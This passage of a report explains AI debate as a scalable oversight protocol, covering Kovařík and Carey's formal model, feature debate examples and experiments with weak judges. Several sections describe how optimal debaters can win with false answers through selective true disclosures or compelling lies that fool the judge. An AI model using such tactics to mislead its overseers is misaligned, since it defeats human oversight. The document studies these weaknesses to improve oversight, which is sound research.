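# The rules a designer sets in an AI debate: questions, answers, language, arguments and stopping

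## What an AI debate is and which parts of it can be designed

In an AI debate, two AI systems each answer a question and take turns arguing for their answers. A judge, usually a person, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot check themselves. In its announcement of the paper, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI said it believed that debate or a similar method could eventually help train systems for work beyond human ability while keeping them in line with human preferences.

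Training needs some signal of what is good and what is bad, and Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how a person could supply it. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. Hardly anyone could demonstrate a backflip in the body of a simulated robot, but anyone can watch one and approve. For other tasks, people can't reliably judge the result either, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A system that pointed out flaws would help, but its criticisms could also be flawed, and so could criticisms of those criticisms. Debate extends this exchange, with two systems criticising each other's arguments until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a person to settle.

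Researchers now use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how people can reliably supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. Such a project involves many small decisions and some unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to find such a fault by reading the finished paper. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), debate has become the leading protocol for this problem, although a judge may still fail to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie when both are beyond the judge's understanding.

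### The holiday example

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the example of a person who asks where to go on vacation. If a single AI system answers "Alaska", the person can't easily judge the answer, since a better place may exist. In a debate, two systems answer: Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The person may be unable to search the world for the best destination but can compare two, and Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead.

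Alice then points out that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska seem better again. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns because they no longer believe another statement could change the person's mind. The person feeling certain does not end the debate, because they may have felt sure of Bali when they had forgotten about the passport, and then sure of Alaska when they did not know about the expedited service.

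The debate leaves out many facts relevant to the choice, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. All the possible arguments and replies form a branching tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. A debater that leaves the path loses. If Alice had answered "Bali" by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. A single path can be enough because each debater picks the reply that damages its opponent most. Similarly, the best opening move in the board game Go depends on an enormous tree of continuations, but one game between two strong players is evidence about the opening, and a novice can count the score at the end.

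Under this debate's rules, an answer is a single destination, a debater who changes their answer loses, and the debate ends when a debater resigns. The same two debaters might have led the same person to choose a different destination if the rules had been different.

### What the designer can and cannot set

To study such rules one at a time, Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, separate what a designer must take as given from what a designer can choose. They call the given part the debate environment. It consists of:

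- the set of possible worlds, W, together with a prior distribution π that states how likely each of them is
- the set of questions, Q
- the set of answers, A
- a measure τ of how far an answer deviates from the truth in a given world, with zero for a correct answer
- the set of checks that the judge could run on the world, each of which narrows down which world is the actual one

Kovařík and Carey call the judge's checks "experiments", but a check can be simple. If the question is which restaurant to visit, the deviation τ might be how dissatisfied a person would be after eating there, and the judge might check by comparing two menus. A check takes less effort than finding out the whole truth, but it may be less reliable.

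The model has six design elements, which are the rules the designer can set. The right-hand column of the table shows one way to set each rule for the holiday debate.

| Design element | Symbol | What the rule fixes | A possible setting for the holiday debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and legal answers | q, A(q) | The question for the debaters, and the answers they may give to it | "Where should I go on vacation?", with any single place as an answer |
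| Communication language | L_c | All the messages that a debater is able to send | Short English sentences |
| Argumentation protocol | P | The messages that may come next, given the question, both answers and the arguments so far | Any sentence that replies to the opponent's last point |
| Termination condition | T | The dialogues that count as finished | A debater has resigned, or ten arguments have gone by |
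| Choice of check | E | The check that the judge runs after a given finished dialogue | Look up how long the passport office takes |
| Payoffs | u₁, u₂ | Each debater's reward, between −1 and 1, given the dialogue and the result of the check | 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser |

Some entries seem to belong on both sides of the division. The environment contains every answer that exists, while the designer decides which of them are legal for the question at hand. Similarly, if the environment allows only one pixel of an image to be inspected, the designer cannot change that limit but does decide which pixel the judge inspects after each possible debate.

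A designer can build some rules into the software and leave others to the judge's discretion. Kovařík and Carey therefore recommend treating the judge as part of the rules instead of as a third player. On this view, changing the judge changes the legal answers, the protocol, how the debate ends and the payoffs, but not the environment or the language.

### The seven steps of the debate game

With the environment and the design elements in place, the debate game runs as follows.

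1. Chance picks a world w according to the prior π. Both debaters see the world and the question q.
2. The debaters pick their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time from the legal answers A(q).
3. The debaters take turns making arguments x₁, x₂ and so on. Each argument must be one that the protocol P allows at that point. They stop when the dialogue t meets the termination condition T.
4. The judge runs one check, e = E(t), and learns its result, e(w).
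5. The debaters receive their payoffs, u₁(t, e(w)) and u₂(t, e(w)), where u₂ = −u₁.
6. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome of the debate. Chance breaks a tie.
7. The debate error is the deviation τ between this outcome and the true answer.

The original game of Irving and colleagues is shorter. The debaters see the question, state their answers and make their statements, then the judge decides. Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning. The game has no explicit world and no measure of error. As in the longer version, nobody assigns the debaters their sides. Each picks the answer it would rather defend, and both may pick the same one. The debaters need to argue only during training. Afterwards, a user can stop once the systems have stated their answers, hoping that training has taught them to give answers that would survive a debate.

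The model generously assumes that both debaters have a full view of the world. Kovařík and Carey note that real debaters may have only partial information, particularly about human preferences. For example, no debater knows for certain what a diner will enjoy. Kovařík and Carey sketch extensions for this and for other complications, including a judge who interrupts with questions and one who may ignore a suspicious debate.

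### Winning and being right

The condition u₂ = −u₁ makes the debate a zero-sum game, in which whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Kovařík and Carey describe good play in such a game using the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. "Optimal play" means play according to such an equilibrium. A two-player zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but a player's expected payoff is the same in all of them, and game theorists call this payoff the value of the game.

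This fact lets the debaters reason backwards. If the two answers are Alaska and Bali, for example, the argument that would follow is itself a zero-sum game, so it has a value, which capable debaters can work out before anyone has spoken. They can do the same for every other pair of answers and enter the results in a large table. Choosing an answer then amounts to choosing a row that an opponent cannot exploit.

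The calculation doesn't use the truth. The entries of the table come from the payoffs, which come from the dialogue and one check. The deviation τ is used only after the game is over, and no debater's reward depends on it. Optimal debaters therefore give the answer that wins, and whether that answer is also true depends on the question and the rules. For a system of algebraic equations or a game of Go, it is easy to see who has won, and the most convincing answer is also the most accurate. Kovařík and Carey warn that when the question is which restaurant or immigration policy to choose, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer.

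They call a debate truth-promoting when optimal play by both sides yields an answer with zero debate error in every world that the prior allows, in every equilibrium, and in every dialogue that an equilibrium can lead to. Few debates will meet this standard, so they also define two looser versions. A debate is ε-truth-promoting if the error never exceeds ε, and ε-truth-promoting in expectation if the error averaged over the worlds is at most ε.

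Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, they expect both debaters in any equilibrium to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They concede that whether it is true in a particular setting is an empirical question.

Optimal play is an idealisation with stronger and weaker forms. In the strongest form, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that an honest debater does best whatever its opponent does. Li and colleagues contrast this with a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which every dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but the reply may depend on the dishonest strategy in a complicated way. They regard dominant strategies as much more stable and tractable targets for training. The difference matters when choosing rules, because a winning reply is of little use to a debater that cannot find it.

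Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier theory mostly analyses the game for a judge whose standards the debaters already know, whereas in training the debaters have to learn those standards from one verdict at a time. They construct cases in which opposed debaters can never learn to give the right answers, although cooperating debaters could do so after a bounded number of mistakes. In other cases, learners with a perfect judge can limit their mistakes to some number d, but if the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the learners are forced to make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d times k.

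These results show that a truth-promoting debate may still train poorly, but they come from specially built cases and do not show how often this happens in practice. The definition is still useful as a minimum requirement, because if a false answer wins under optimal play, stronger debaters will, if anything, find it more reliably.

### Feature debate

The general model covers almost any debate, so it predicts little about a particular one. Kovařík and Carey therefore add a toy version, feature debate, in which they can calculate the winning answers. The idea comes from Irving and colleagues' digit-recognition experiment, in which debaters reveal single pixels of an image to a judge who cannot see the rest.

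In feature debate, a world w is an infinite list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question is what value some function f of those features takes, also between 0 and 1. Yes-or-no questions use the values 1 and 0, and questions about how likely something is or to what degree it holds can also use the numbers in between. The debaters answer with a number, and the debate error is the distance between that number and the true value f(w).

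Each argument reveals the value of one feature, such as "feature 7 has the value 0.3". The debate lasts N rounds, and each debater makes one argument per round, so the judge hears 2N arguments. The first debater is chosen at random. On each turn, a debater can reveal any feature that hasn't already been revealed. Because the list of features is infinite and a question may depend on only a few of them, a debater with nothing helpful to reveal can pass by revealing an irrelevant one.

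After the last argument the judge forms a final belief, written f̂, which is the expected value of f given the revealed features. The payoff to debater 1 is

u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and debater 2 receives the negative of that. A debater thus gains when its own answer lies close to the judge's final belief and when its opponent's answer lies far away.

Two simplifications make the calculations possible. The first is that debaters never lie about a feature. The justification is that lying would be a losing move, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge, who can check any one feature, could test the claim and penalize the liar. The second is that the judge knows the true prior and updates on each revealed feature exactly as probability theory requires.

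But this judge ignores the fact that two interested parties selected the revealed features. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) shows how much that can matter, using a model of two opposed advocates. In its example, an observation equals 9 with probability one fifth and 4 with probability four fifths, so the correct average is 5. The advocate who wants a high estimate shows only nines, and the one who wants a low estimate shows only fours. If they show equally many of each, a receiver who simply averages the items gets 6.5, although every item is true.

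A different rule fixes this problem, even if the receiver reasons no better than before. Suppose both advocates hold the same number of observations, each observation has its own slot in the display, and an advocate who withholds an observation leaves its slot empty. With many observations, the first advocate fills about a fifth of its slots and the second about four fifths. The display then holds 20 percent nines and 80 percent fours, which average 5.

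Much of the economic literature on disclosure assumes the opposite kind of receiver, a sceptic who asks why an advocate stayed silent. Experiments that Cao and Sun cite suggest that people are less sceptical than that theory requires, but not wholly credulous. The judge in feature debate is therefore an extreme case of the lack of scepticism that real people seem to show.

### A game with two switches

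The smallest interesting feature debate has one round and two relevant features. This example adapts a question from Kovařík and Carey. A corridor has a lamp with a switch at each end, and the lamp is on when exactly one of the switches is up. The question is whether the lamp is on, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each switch is up with probability 0.1, independently of the other, and the judge knows this. Suppose both switches are up. The lamp is then off, so the true answer is 0.

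The judge's belief that the lamp is on depends on which switches the debaters reveal:

| Revealed to the judge | Judge's belief that the lamp is on |
|---|---|
| Neither switch | 0.18 |
| One switch, which is up | 0.90 |
| Both switches, both up | 0 |

Before either switch is revealed, the judge believes the lamp is on with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, the chance that exactly one switch is up. Once the judge learns that one switch is up, the lamp is probably on, because the other switch is probably down. The judge needs to know the positions of both switches to be sure of the truth, but each debater can make only one argument.

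Suppose one debater gives the true answer, 0, and its rival answers 0.5. The truthful debater tries to lower the judge's belief, and the rival tries to raise it.

Suppose first that the truthful debater speaks last. If the rival opens by revealing a switch, the truthful debater reveals the other one and the belief falls to 0, so the rival does better by passing. The truthful debater passes too, because revealing a single switch would raise the belief to 0.90. The belief stays at 0.18, and the truthful debater earns |0.18 − 0.5| − |0.18 − 0| = 0.14.

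When the rival speaks last, it can bring the judge's belief to 0.90 whatever the truthful debater does, by passing if the truthful debater revealed a switch and revealing one if the truthful debater passed. The truthful debater then earns |0.90 − 0.5| − |0.90 − 0| = −0.5. Each order is equally likely, so the truthful debater loses 0.18 on average. A rival that answers 0.18 instead of 0.5 beats the truthful debater by 0.18 in either order. This happens even though neither debater says anything false and the judge's arithmetic is correct.

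Kovařík and Carey prove a general result, Lemma 8, that gives the winning answers directly. When one debater tries to raise the judge's belief, the other tries to lower it, and both argue optimally, the judge's final belief is f̂↑↓ if the debater lowering it speaks last and f̂↓↑ if the debater raising it speaks last. Speaking last is an advantage, so f̂↑↓ is never larger than f̂↓↑. If the order of speaking is random, the optimal answers are exactly those in the interval from f̂↑↓ to f̂↓↑, and they all do equally well on average.

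When both switches are up, the interval runs from 0.18 to 0.90, and the true answer, 0, lies outside it. The lemma also gives the worst-case debate error in a world, which is the distance from the truth to the farther end of the interval, here 0.90. Both switches are up in only one case out of a hundred. When both are down, the interval shrinks to the single answer 0.10, and the truth is 0. When exactly one is up, it shrinks to 0.90, and the truth is 1. The error is 0.10 in each of these worlds, so the average error over all worlds is at most 0.108.

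## Which questions to put to the debaters

A designer writes the rules of a debate for a set of possible questions, Q. Someone then chooses one question, q, from that set for the debaters to argue about. Kovařík and Carey note that the designer, the person who chooses the question and the judge may be different people or the same person. For example, an engineer might design the debate, a customer ask the question, and a hired reviewer judge the answers.

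The same rules can work for some questions but not others. Kovařík and Carey therefore describe the ideal version of the design problem as finding the questions to which optimal debaters give only true answers, given an environment and a set of rules. A customer who doesn't know which questions these are may ask a different one and get a false answer.

### Questions as functions of the world

Many questions ask for the output of a function that takes a world and returns the answer that is true in that world. For "How far away is the Moon?" the function returns a distance, and for "Which digit is in this picture?" it returns a digit. Feature debate only allows answers between 0 and 1, but a designer can rescale a distance to fit that range. If an answer consists of several numbers, the designer can hold a separate debate about each one, so "Where is the ship?" becomes one debate about latitude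 and another about longitude.

A question written this way is separate from the material it is about, so "Which digit is in this picture?" is six words long however large the picture is. In the digit experiment of Irving and colleagues, the judge sees only the pixels that the debaters reveal. In experiments with long texts, the debaters quote short passages and software confirms that the quotes are genuine. A question about millions of web pages could work the same way if the debaters pointed the judge to the few passages that matter.

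How well this works depends on how much a debater has to reveal to establish its answer. Kovařík and Carey construct three kinds of question on which debate works badly, which they call unfair, unstable and distracting. In the small examples below, K is the number of features that the answer depends on and N is again the number of rounds.

### Unfair questions

A buyer asks whether all three clauses of a contract are harmless. Each clause is a feature, so K = 3, and a feature has the value 1 if the clause is harmless and 0 if it isn't. All three clauses are harmless, so the true answer is 1. The debate lasts N = 2 rounds.

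A debater must reveal all three features to prove that the answer is "yes", but it can make only two arguments. A debater arguing for "no" would need just one harmful clause. There isn't one here, but the "no" debater doesn't have to prove anything and can pass.

Suppose the judge thinks each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The judge's belief that all three are 1 starts at 1/8, rises to 1/4 after the truthful debater's first argument and reaches 1/2 after its second. The debate ends there, so the only optimal answer is 0.5 and the debate error is 0.5. A debater that truthfully answers 1 loses by 0.5 to one that answers 0.5.

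The error grows if the judge finds harmless clauses surprising. If each feature has only a 0.1 chance of being 1, the final belief is 0.1 and the error is 0.9. Kovařík and Carey reach the maximal error of 1 by using a continuous prior, under which a feature can take any value between 0 and 1 and has zero chance of being exactly 1. Even after seeing two features that are exactly 1, the judge gives the third no chance of being 1, so the belief stays at 0.

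These are errors in the worst possible world. With fair coins, the eight possible contracts are equally likely. Seven contain a harmful clause, which the debater arguing for "no" can show, so the error is 0 in those cases and about 0.06 on average over all eight. A more suspicious judge would also do better in the remaining case, because the debater needed to show only one harmful clause and failed to do so in two chances.

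### Unstable questions

If the question is instead whether the number of 1s is odd, and the same three features all equal 1, the true answer is again 1. With fair coins, the judge's belief stays at 1/2 until the judge has seen all three features, because any unseen features are equally likely to make the total odd or even. Neither debater can reveal three features in two rounds, and the debater that would lose if all three were revealed has no reason to help. The only optimal answer is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 in every world, so the average error is also 0.5.

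The belief swings instead when the prior is skewed, for instance when each feature has a 0.1 chance of being 1, as in the example of the lamp and two switches.

| Features revealed, all equal to 1 | Judge's belief that the number of 1s is odd |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24 |
| One | 0.82 |
| Two | 0.10 |
| All three | 1 |

At each stage the judge expects the remaining features to be 0 and is fairly confident about the answer, but each new 1 reverses the judge's opinion. With two rounds and optimal play, the judge's belief ends at 0.10 if the debater trying to lower it speaks last and at 0.82 if the debater trying to raise it does. The true answer lies outside this interval, and the error can be up to 0.90.

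Kovařík and Carey suggest a simple test for such trouble: reversing the order of speaking. If the payoffs change a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. In feature debate, the worst-case error is at least half the gap between the two final beliefs, which is 0.36 here. But a debate can pass this test and still have a large error. In both fair-coin examples, the order of speaking makes no difference, yet the error is 0.5.

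### Distracting questions

Some questions allow an argument that looks damaging and takes time to answer. Suppose someone asks whether a used car is safe to drive. The car is safe if its brakes work and either the manufacturer hasn't recalled it for a faulty part or a garage has replaced that part. The judge believes that the brakes work with probability 0.5, that the car was recalled with probability 0.01, and that the part was replaced with probability 0.01, all independently. In fact the brakes work, the manufacturer has recalled the car, and a garage has replaced the part, so the car is safe.

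Without the possibility of a recall, one round would be enough, because the truthful debater could reveal that the brakes work. The recall changes this:

| Revealed to the judge | Judge's belief that the car is safe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.495 |
| The brakes work | 0.99 |
| The brakes work, and there was a recall | 0.01 |
| There was a recall, and a garage replaced the part | 0.50 |
| All three facts | 1 |

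The recall and the replacement are equally unlikely, and before the debate they hardly affect the judge's belief. But once the opponent mentions the recall, the truthful debater has to use an argument to mention the replacement. If the truthful debater speaks first, its best move is to mention the replacement before the opponent can mention the recall. Either way, in a one-round debate it has no argument left for the brakes, and the judge's belief ends at 0.50. With a second round, it could raise that belief to 1.

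Kovařík and Carey show that this can get much worse. A question may contain many such pairs of problem and fix, and the truthful debater uses up a round on each. The fix for a single problem may also have several parts, so the debater needs several rounds to explain away one argument. They warn that failures that are rare with an unbiased judge might become normal with a biased one.

Questions that people settle by weighing pros and cons work better in debate. If each fact is independent evidence for or against an answer, each debater presents its strongest facts. The order of speaking then makes no difference, and there is only one optimal answer. That answer can still be wrong if the facts neither debater presented favour one side.

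### Experiments with hidden texts

Most early experiments with language used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) gave human judges 90 seconds with the story and one argument for each of two answers. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added counter-arguments, which did not help either.

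Later experimenters hid the story from the judge, except for the passages the debaters quoted. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges did better after a debate between two people than after consultancy, in which one person argued unopposed for one answer (p = 0.04).

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared questions with and without hidden information. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Five others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, with nothing hidden. The ninth combined text with images that everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models, from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, played the judge. These models are now several generations old.

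When there was a hidden article, debate made every judge except Gemma 7B more accurate than answering alone did. All the judges did best when they could read the article. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. On the questions with images, debate made no significant difference compared with answering alone.

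Debate beat consultancy in all three groups, but Kenton and colleagues caution that consultancy was a weak comparison, since the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. They also suspect that the judges' earlier training favoured answering questions directly over judging debates. If so, their results may understate how much debate could help a judge practised at judging debates.

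### Whether hiding the text is a fair test

When an experiment hides a story from the judge, the debaters know more than the judge even if both read equally well. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* objects that this gap is artificial and a poor substitute for a difference in ability, since a sophisticated lie can also fool a judge who has all the relevant material. The paper tested expert-level questions with judges weaker than the debaters, and accuracy was 49.2 percent with standard debate and 62.1 percent with its own cooperative protocol.

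The reply is that some expertise consists of knowing more. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) hides the story from the judges to model debaters with "superior access to information", and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) hides it to turn capable readers into non-experts. Lechner and colleagues give this choice some independent support. They argue that AI systems will probably surpass people more by learning facts that people haven't learned than by raw computation.

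Success on hidden-text questions is better evidence that debate works for questions about documents than for questions that require expertise in general. In the hidden-text experiments, software can confirm each quote for the judge. If a debater instead relies on something it has learned, such as general knowledge of chemistry, there may be no text to check it against.

The alternative is to hide nothing and use a weaker model as the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that such a judge may reason too poorly to follow the arguments, and that the gap between two models may not resemble the gap between people and far more capable AI systems.

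*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tests a gap in knowledge between debaters and judges without hiding a text from the judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair before non-expert human judges, about half of whom began with a false belief about the general topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it (p = 0.028). Consultancy did not improve accuracy.

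This result is encouraging for questions that depend on expertise, although the human judges were still wrong about two times in five. Results for AI judges on the same material were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The AI judges already knew most of the answers, so debate could add less than it had for the human judges.

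### Code and logic questions

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used questions that involve no hidden information and have answers a computer can check. These were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. One model, the proposer, solved the problem and defended its solution. A copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree and give reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

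For comparison, the judge also assessed solutions that only the proposer had defended. This is a fairer form of consultancy than the one in Kenton and colleagues' main comparison, because the proposer never has to argue for an answer it would reject.

Elasky and colleagues measured the judges' performance by macro-F1. An F1 score combines two rates: how often the judge is right when it gives a certain verdict, and what share of the solutions that deserve that verdict receive it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". Unlike plain accuracy, macro-F1 doesn't reward a judge for approving everything when most solutions are correct.

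| Task | Debater | Judge | Solved alone by debater | Solved alone by judge | Gain of debate over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
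| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two differences are not statistically significant. To explain the pattern, Elasky and colleagues say that the critic must give the judge a "usable advantage". The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. The pattern can't be explained by whether the debater model is better at checking solutions than at producing them, because it was better at checking in all five pairings, including the two where debate brought no gain.

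*When does debate help a weak judge?*, an informal account of the study by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a problem that shows how a debate can succeed. The task was to build a tree (a branching structure of n connected points) whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was smaller than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. On its own, the judge tried the supplied examples and approved the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a case that broke the program, n = 3 and s = 3, which is impossible because the sum must be at least 5. The judge worked through this case and changed its verdict.

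In another problem, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly wrote in its table of checks that the program had a special rule for 0, and it rejected the objection with high confidence. This was typical of that pairing. Among its correct verdicts, the share that involved real checking fell from 67–82 percent under consultancy to 16–31 percent when a critic took part.

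A program is correct only if it works for every input, and a single failing input proves it wrong. The question "Is this program correct?" therefore favors "no", and is unfair in the same way as the question about the contract. The results fit this. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving incorrect solutions. Judges did not become much more likely to reject correct ones, probably in part because the critic was free to agree and so never had to attack a sound program.

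Mathematics problems marked only on the final answer were less suitable. In pilot debates, models often reached the correct answer through steps that made no sense, so a critic could refute a step without showing that the answer was wrong. Elasky and colleagues expect better results if graders mark each step against a list of requirements, since a debater can dispute each requirement as a separate, smaller claim.

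Their explanation remains a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so we can't tell from the data whether one matters more. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0. The tasks were also programs that a computer can test, which don't need a debate to grade them. Elasky and colleagues chose them so that they could measure the judge's mistakes, and they leave open whether the same mechanism works for research plans or experimental designs.

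### Questions that debaters can learn to answer

The choice of questions also affects training. In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters face a series of yes-or-no questions and see only the judge's verdicts, never the true answers. They start with a set of judges they consider possible, each of which implies a true answer to every question. Whether the debaters can learn depends on the whole set of questions and possible judges rather than on any single question.

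Lechner and colleagues measure the difficulty by what they call the debate learning dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best pair of cooperating debaters that don't act at random. The adversary chooses the questions and the verdicts, but must keep the verdicts consistent with at least one of the possible judges. Such debaters can learn to answer the questions if the dimension is finite, but if it is infinite, there is no limit on their mistakes.

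Opposed debaters can fail even on a single question asked repeatedly. In one of the paper's examples, a proposer answers "yes" or "no" and supports its answer with one of two arguments. One leads the judge to the true answer whatever the opponent replies, while the other, weaker argument lets the opponent's reply decide the verdict. A proposer that starts with a random guess has a one-in-four chance of combining the wrong answer with the weaker argument. If the opponent refutes this combination, the proposer has to try something else. But if the opponent lets it pass, the wrong answer wins and the proposer has no reason to change it.

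Which of these happens depends on the opponent's training goal. If the opponent is trained to minimise its worst-case losses, refuting the proposer is no better than doing nothing, because in the worst case the proposer always uses the decisive argument and the opponent loses every round. If it is trained to minimise only the losses it could have avoided, it learns to refute whatever it can, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

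The judge's reliability on the chosen questions matters more in debate than in ordinary training, because wrong verdicts can multiply the debaters' mistakes. In standard online learning, where a learner sees the answer after each guess, the learner's error rate eventually falls to about the share of those answers that are wrong, but in learning from debate it may never fall that far. This is a worst-case result, but judges can be wrong often. Carro and colleagues' human judges were wrong after about 42 percent of debates. Questions on which judges do this poorly may be useful for testing debate, but they are risky for training debaters.

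## Which answers the debaters may give

For each question q, the designer fixes the set of legal answers, A(q). The smallest useful set has two members, as in Kovařík and Carey's example of software that accepts only "yes" or "no". A longer list might contain the ten digits, for a picture of a handwritten digit, or the options in a multiple-choice exam. The set can also contain every number between 0 and 1, as in feature debate. Free text allows almost any answer, and Irving and colleagues have in mind answers up to the length of a moderately long sentence.

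Software can easily enforce a short list of allowed answers, but whoever writes the list has to make sure that it contains a correct one. If a list of holiday destinations omits the best one, the debaters can't name it. Free text avoids this problem but makes answers harder to compare. Software can tell that 0.7 and 0.8 are different, but it may not be able to tell whether "Alaska" and "a cabin near Anchorage" are different answers. This matters if the rules require the debaters to disagree.

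### The answering phase as a matrix game

Kovařík and Carey divide a debate into an answering phase and an argumentation phase. The answering phase can be represented by the table of argument values described earlier, which game theorists call a matrix game. The rows are debater 1's possible answers, the columns are debater 2's, and each entry is debater 1's expected payoff when both argue optimally. If chance decides who argues first and the rules treat both debaters alike, swapping their answers reverses the sign of the payoff, so the payoff is 0 when both give the same answer.

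Suppose the true answer to a question is 1, and optimal argument leaves the judge with a belief of 0.7 whoever speaks first. This can happen with questions that people settle by weighing pros and cons. Under the payoff rule of feature debate, part of the table looks like this:

| Debater 1's answer | Debater 2 answers 0 | Debater 2 answers 0.7 | Debater 2 answers 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
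| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 |

The row for 0.7 has no negative entries, so a debater who gives that answer never loses. If every number between 0 and 1 is allowed, 0.7 is the only optimal answer, as Lemma 8 implies, and the debate error is 0.3. If only 0 and 1 are allowed, the row and column for 0.7 are removed. Then 1 beats 0 by 0.4, both debaters answer 1, and the error is 0.

Suppose instead that the argument leaves the judge's belief at 0.3. If the debaters are free to choose a number, they answer 0.3 and the error is 0.7. If they can only answer yes or no, they answer no, which counts as 0, and the error is 1. These figures and those for the lamp below come from applying the payoff rule in Kovařík and Carey's paper to examples invented for this report.

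A yes-or-no set therefore rounds the judge's belief to the nearer end, which reduces the error when the judge leans the right way and increases it otherwise. In the earlier example of the lamp and two switches, rounding helps far more often than it hurts. Unless both switches are up, the debaters' numerical answer is off by 0.10, and rounding removes this error. When both are up, the judge ends at 0.18 or 0.90 depending on who speaks last. The average is 0.54, so "on" narrowly wins and the error is 1. Because this happens only once in a hundred times, the average error is 0.01, compared with up to 0.108 for numerical answers. However, a user who reads "on" can't tell whether the judge was nearly certain or nearly undecided.

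The table also shows why an answer that wins most of its debates can still be a poor choice for a debater. If the true answer beats 99 false answers but loses to another false answer that nothing beats, optimal debaters will both give that unbeaten answer. There may also be no single best answer. If Bali beats Alaska, Alaska beats Rome and Rome beats Bali by equal margins, optimal debaters choose among the three at random, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the same question can produce a different destination each time.

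Something similar happens in feature debate if the same debater always argues first. Kovařík and Carey note that the debater who argues second should then toss a coin to choose between the two ends of the interval of possible final beliefs, which are 0.18 and 0.90 when both switches are up. Choosing the order of argument at random removes the need for this coin toss.

When debaters answer in free text, the full table is too large to write down. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) studies games whose moves are sentences and for which standard methods of computing good play are infeasible. It replaces the table with "oracles", which find good replies on request and represent access to AI models. In its experiments with AI debate, adding random noise to the search for replies improved play, as its theory predicts.

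Lechner and colleagues describe two studies of this kind, in which the debaters' average play approaches an equilibrium over many repetitions. Their objection to earlier theory also applies to these studies, because the debaters never have to learn the judge's standards. Both studies also assume that the equilibrium answer is correct.

### Precommitment and the digit experiment

Precommitment requires a debater to state an answer first and keep to it. In the holiday debate, a debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii therefore loses. Irving and colleagues' 2018 experiment with handwritten digits measures the value of this rule.

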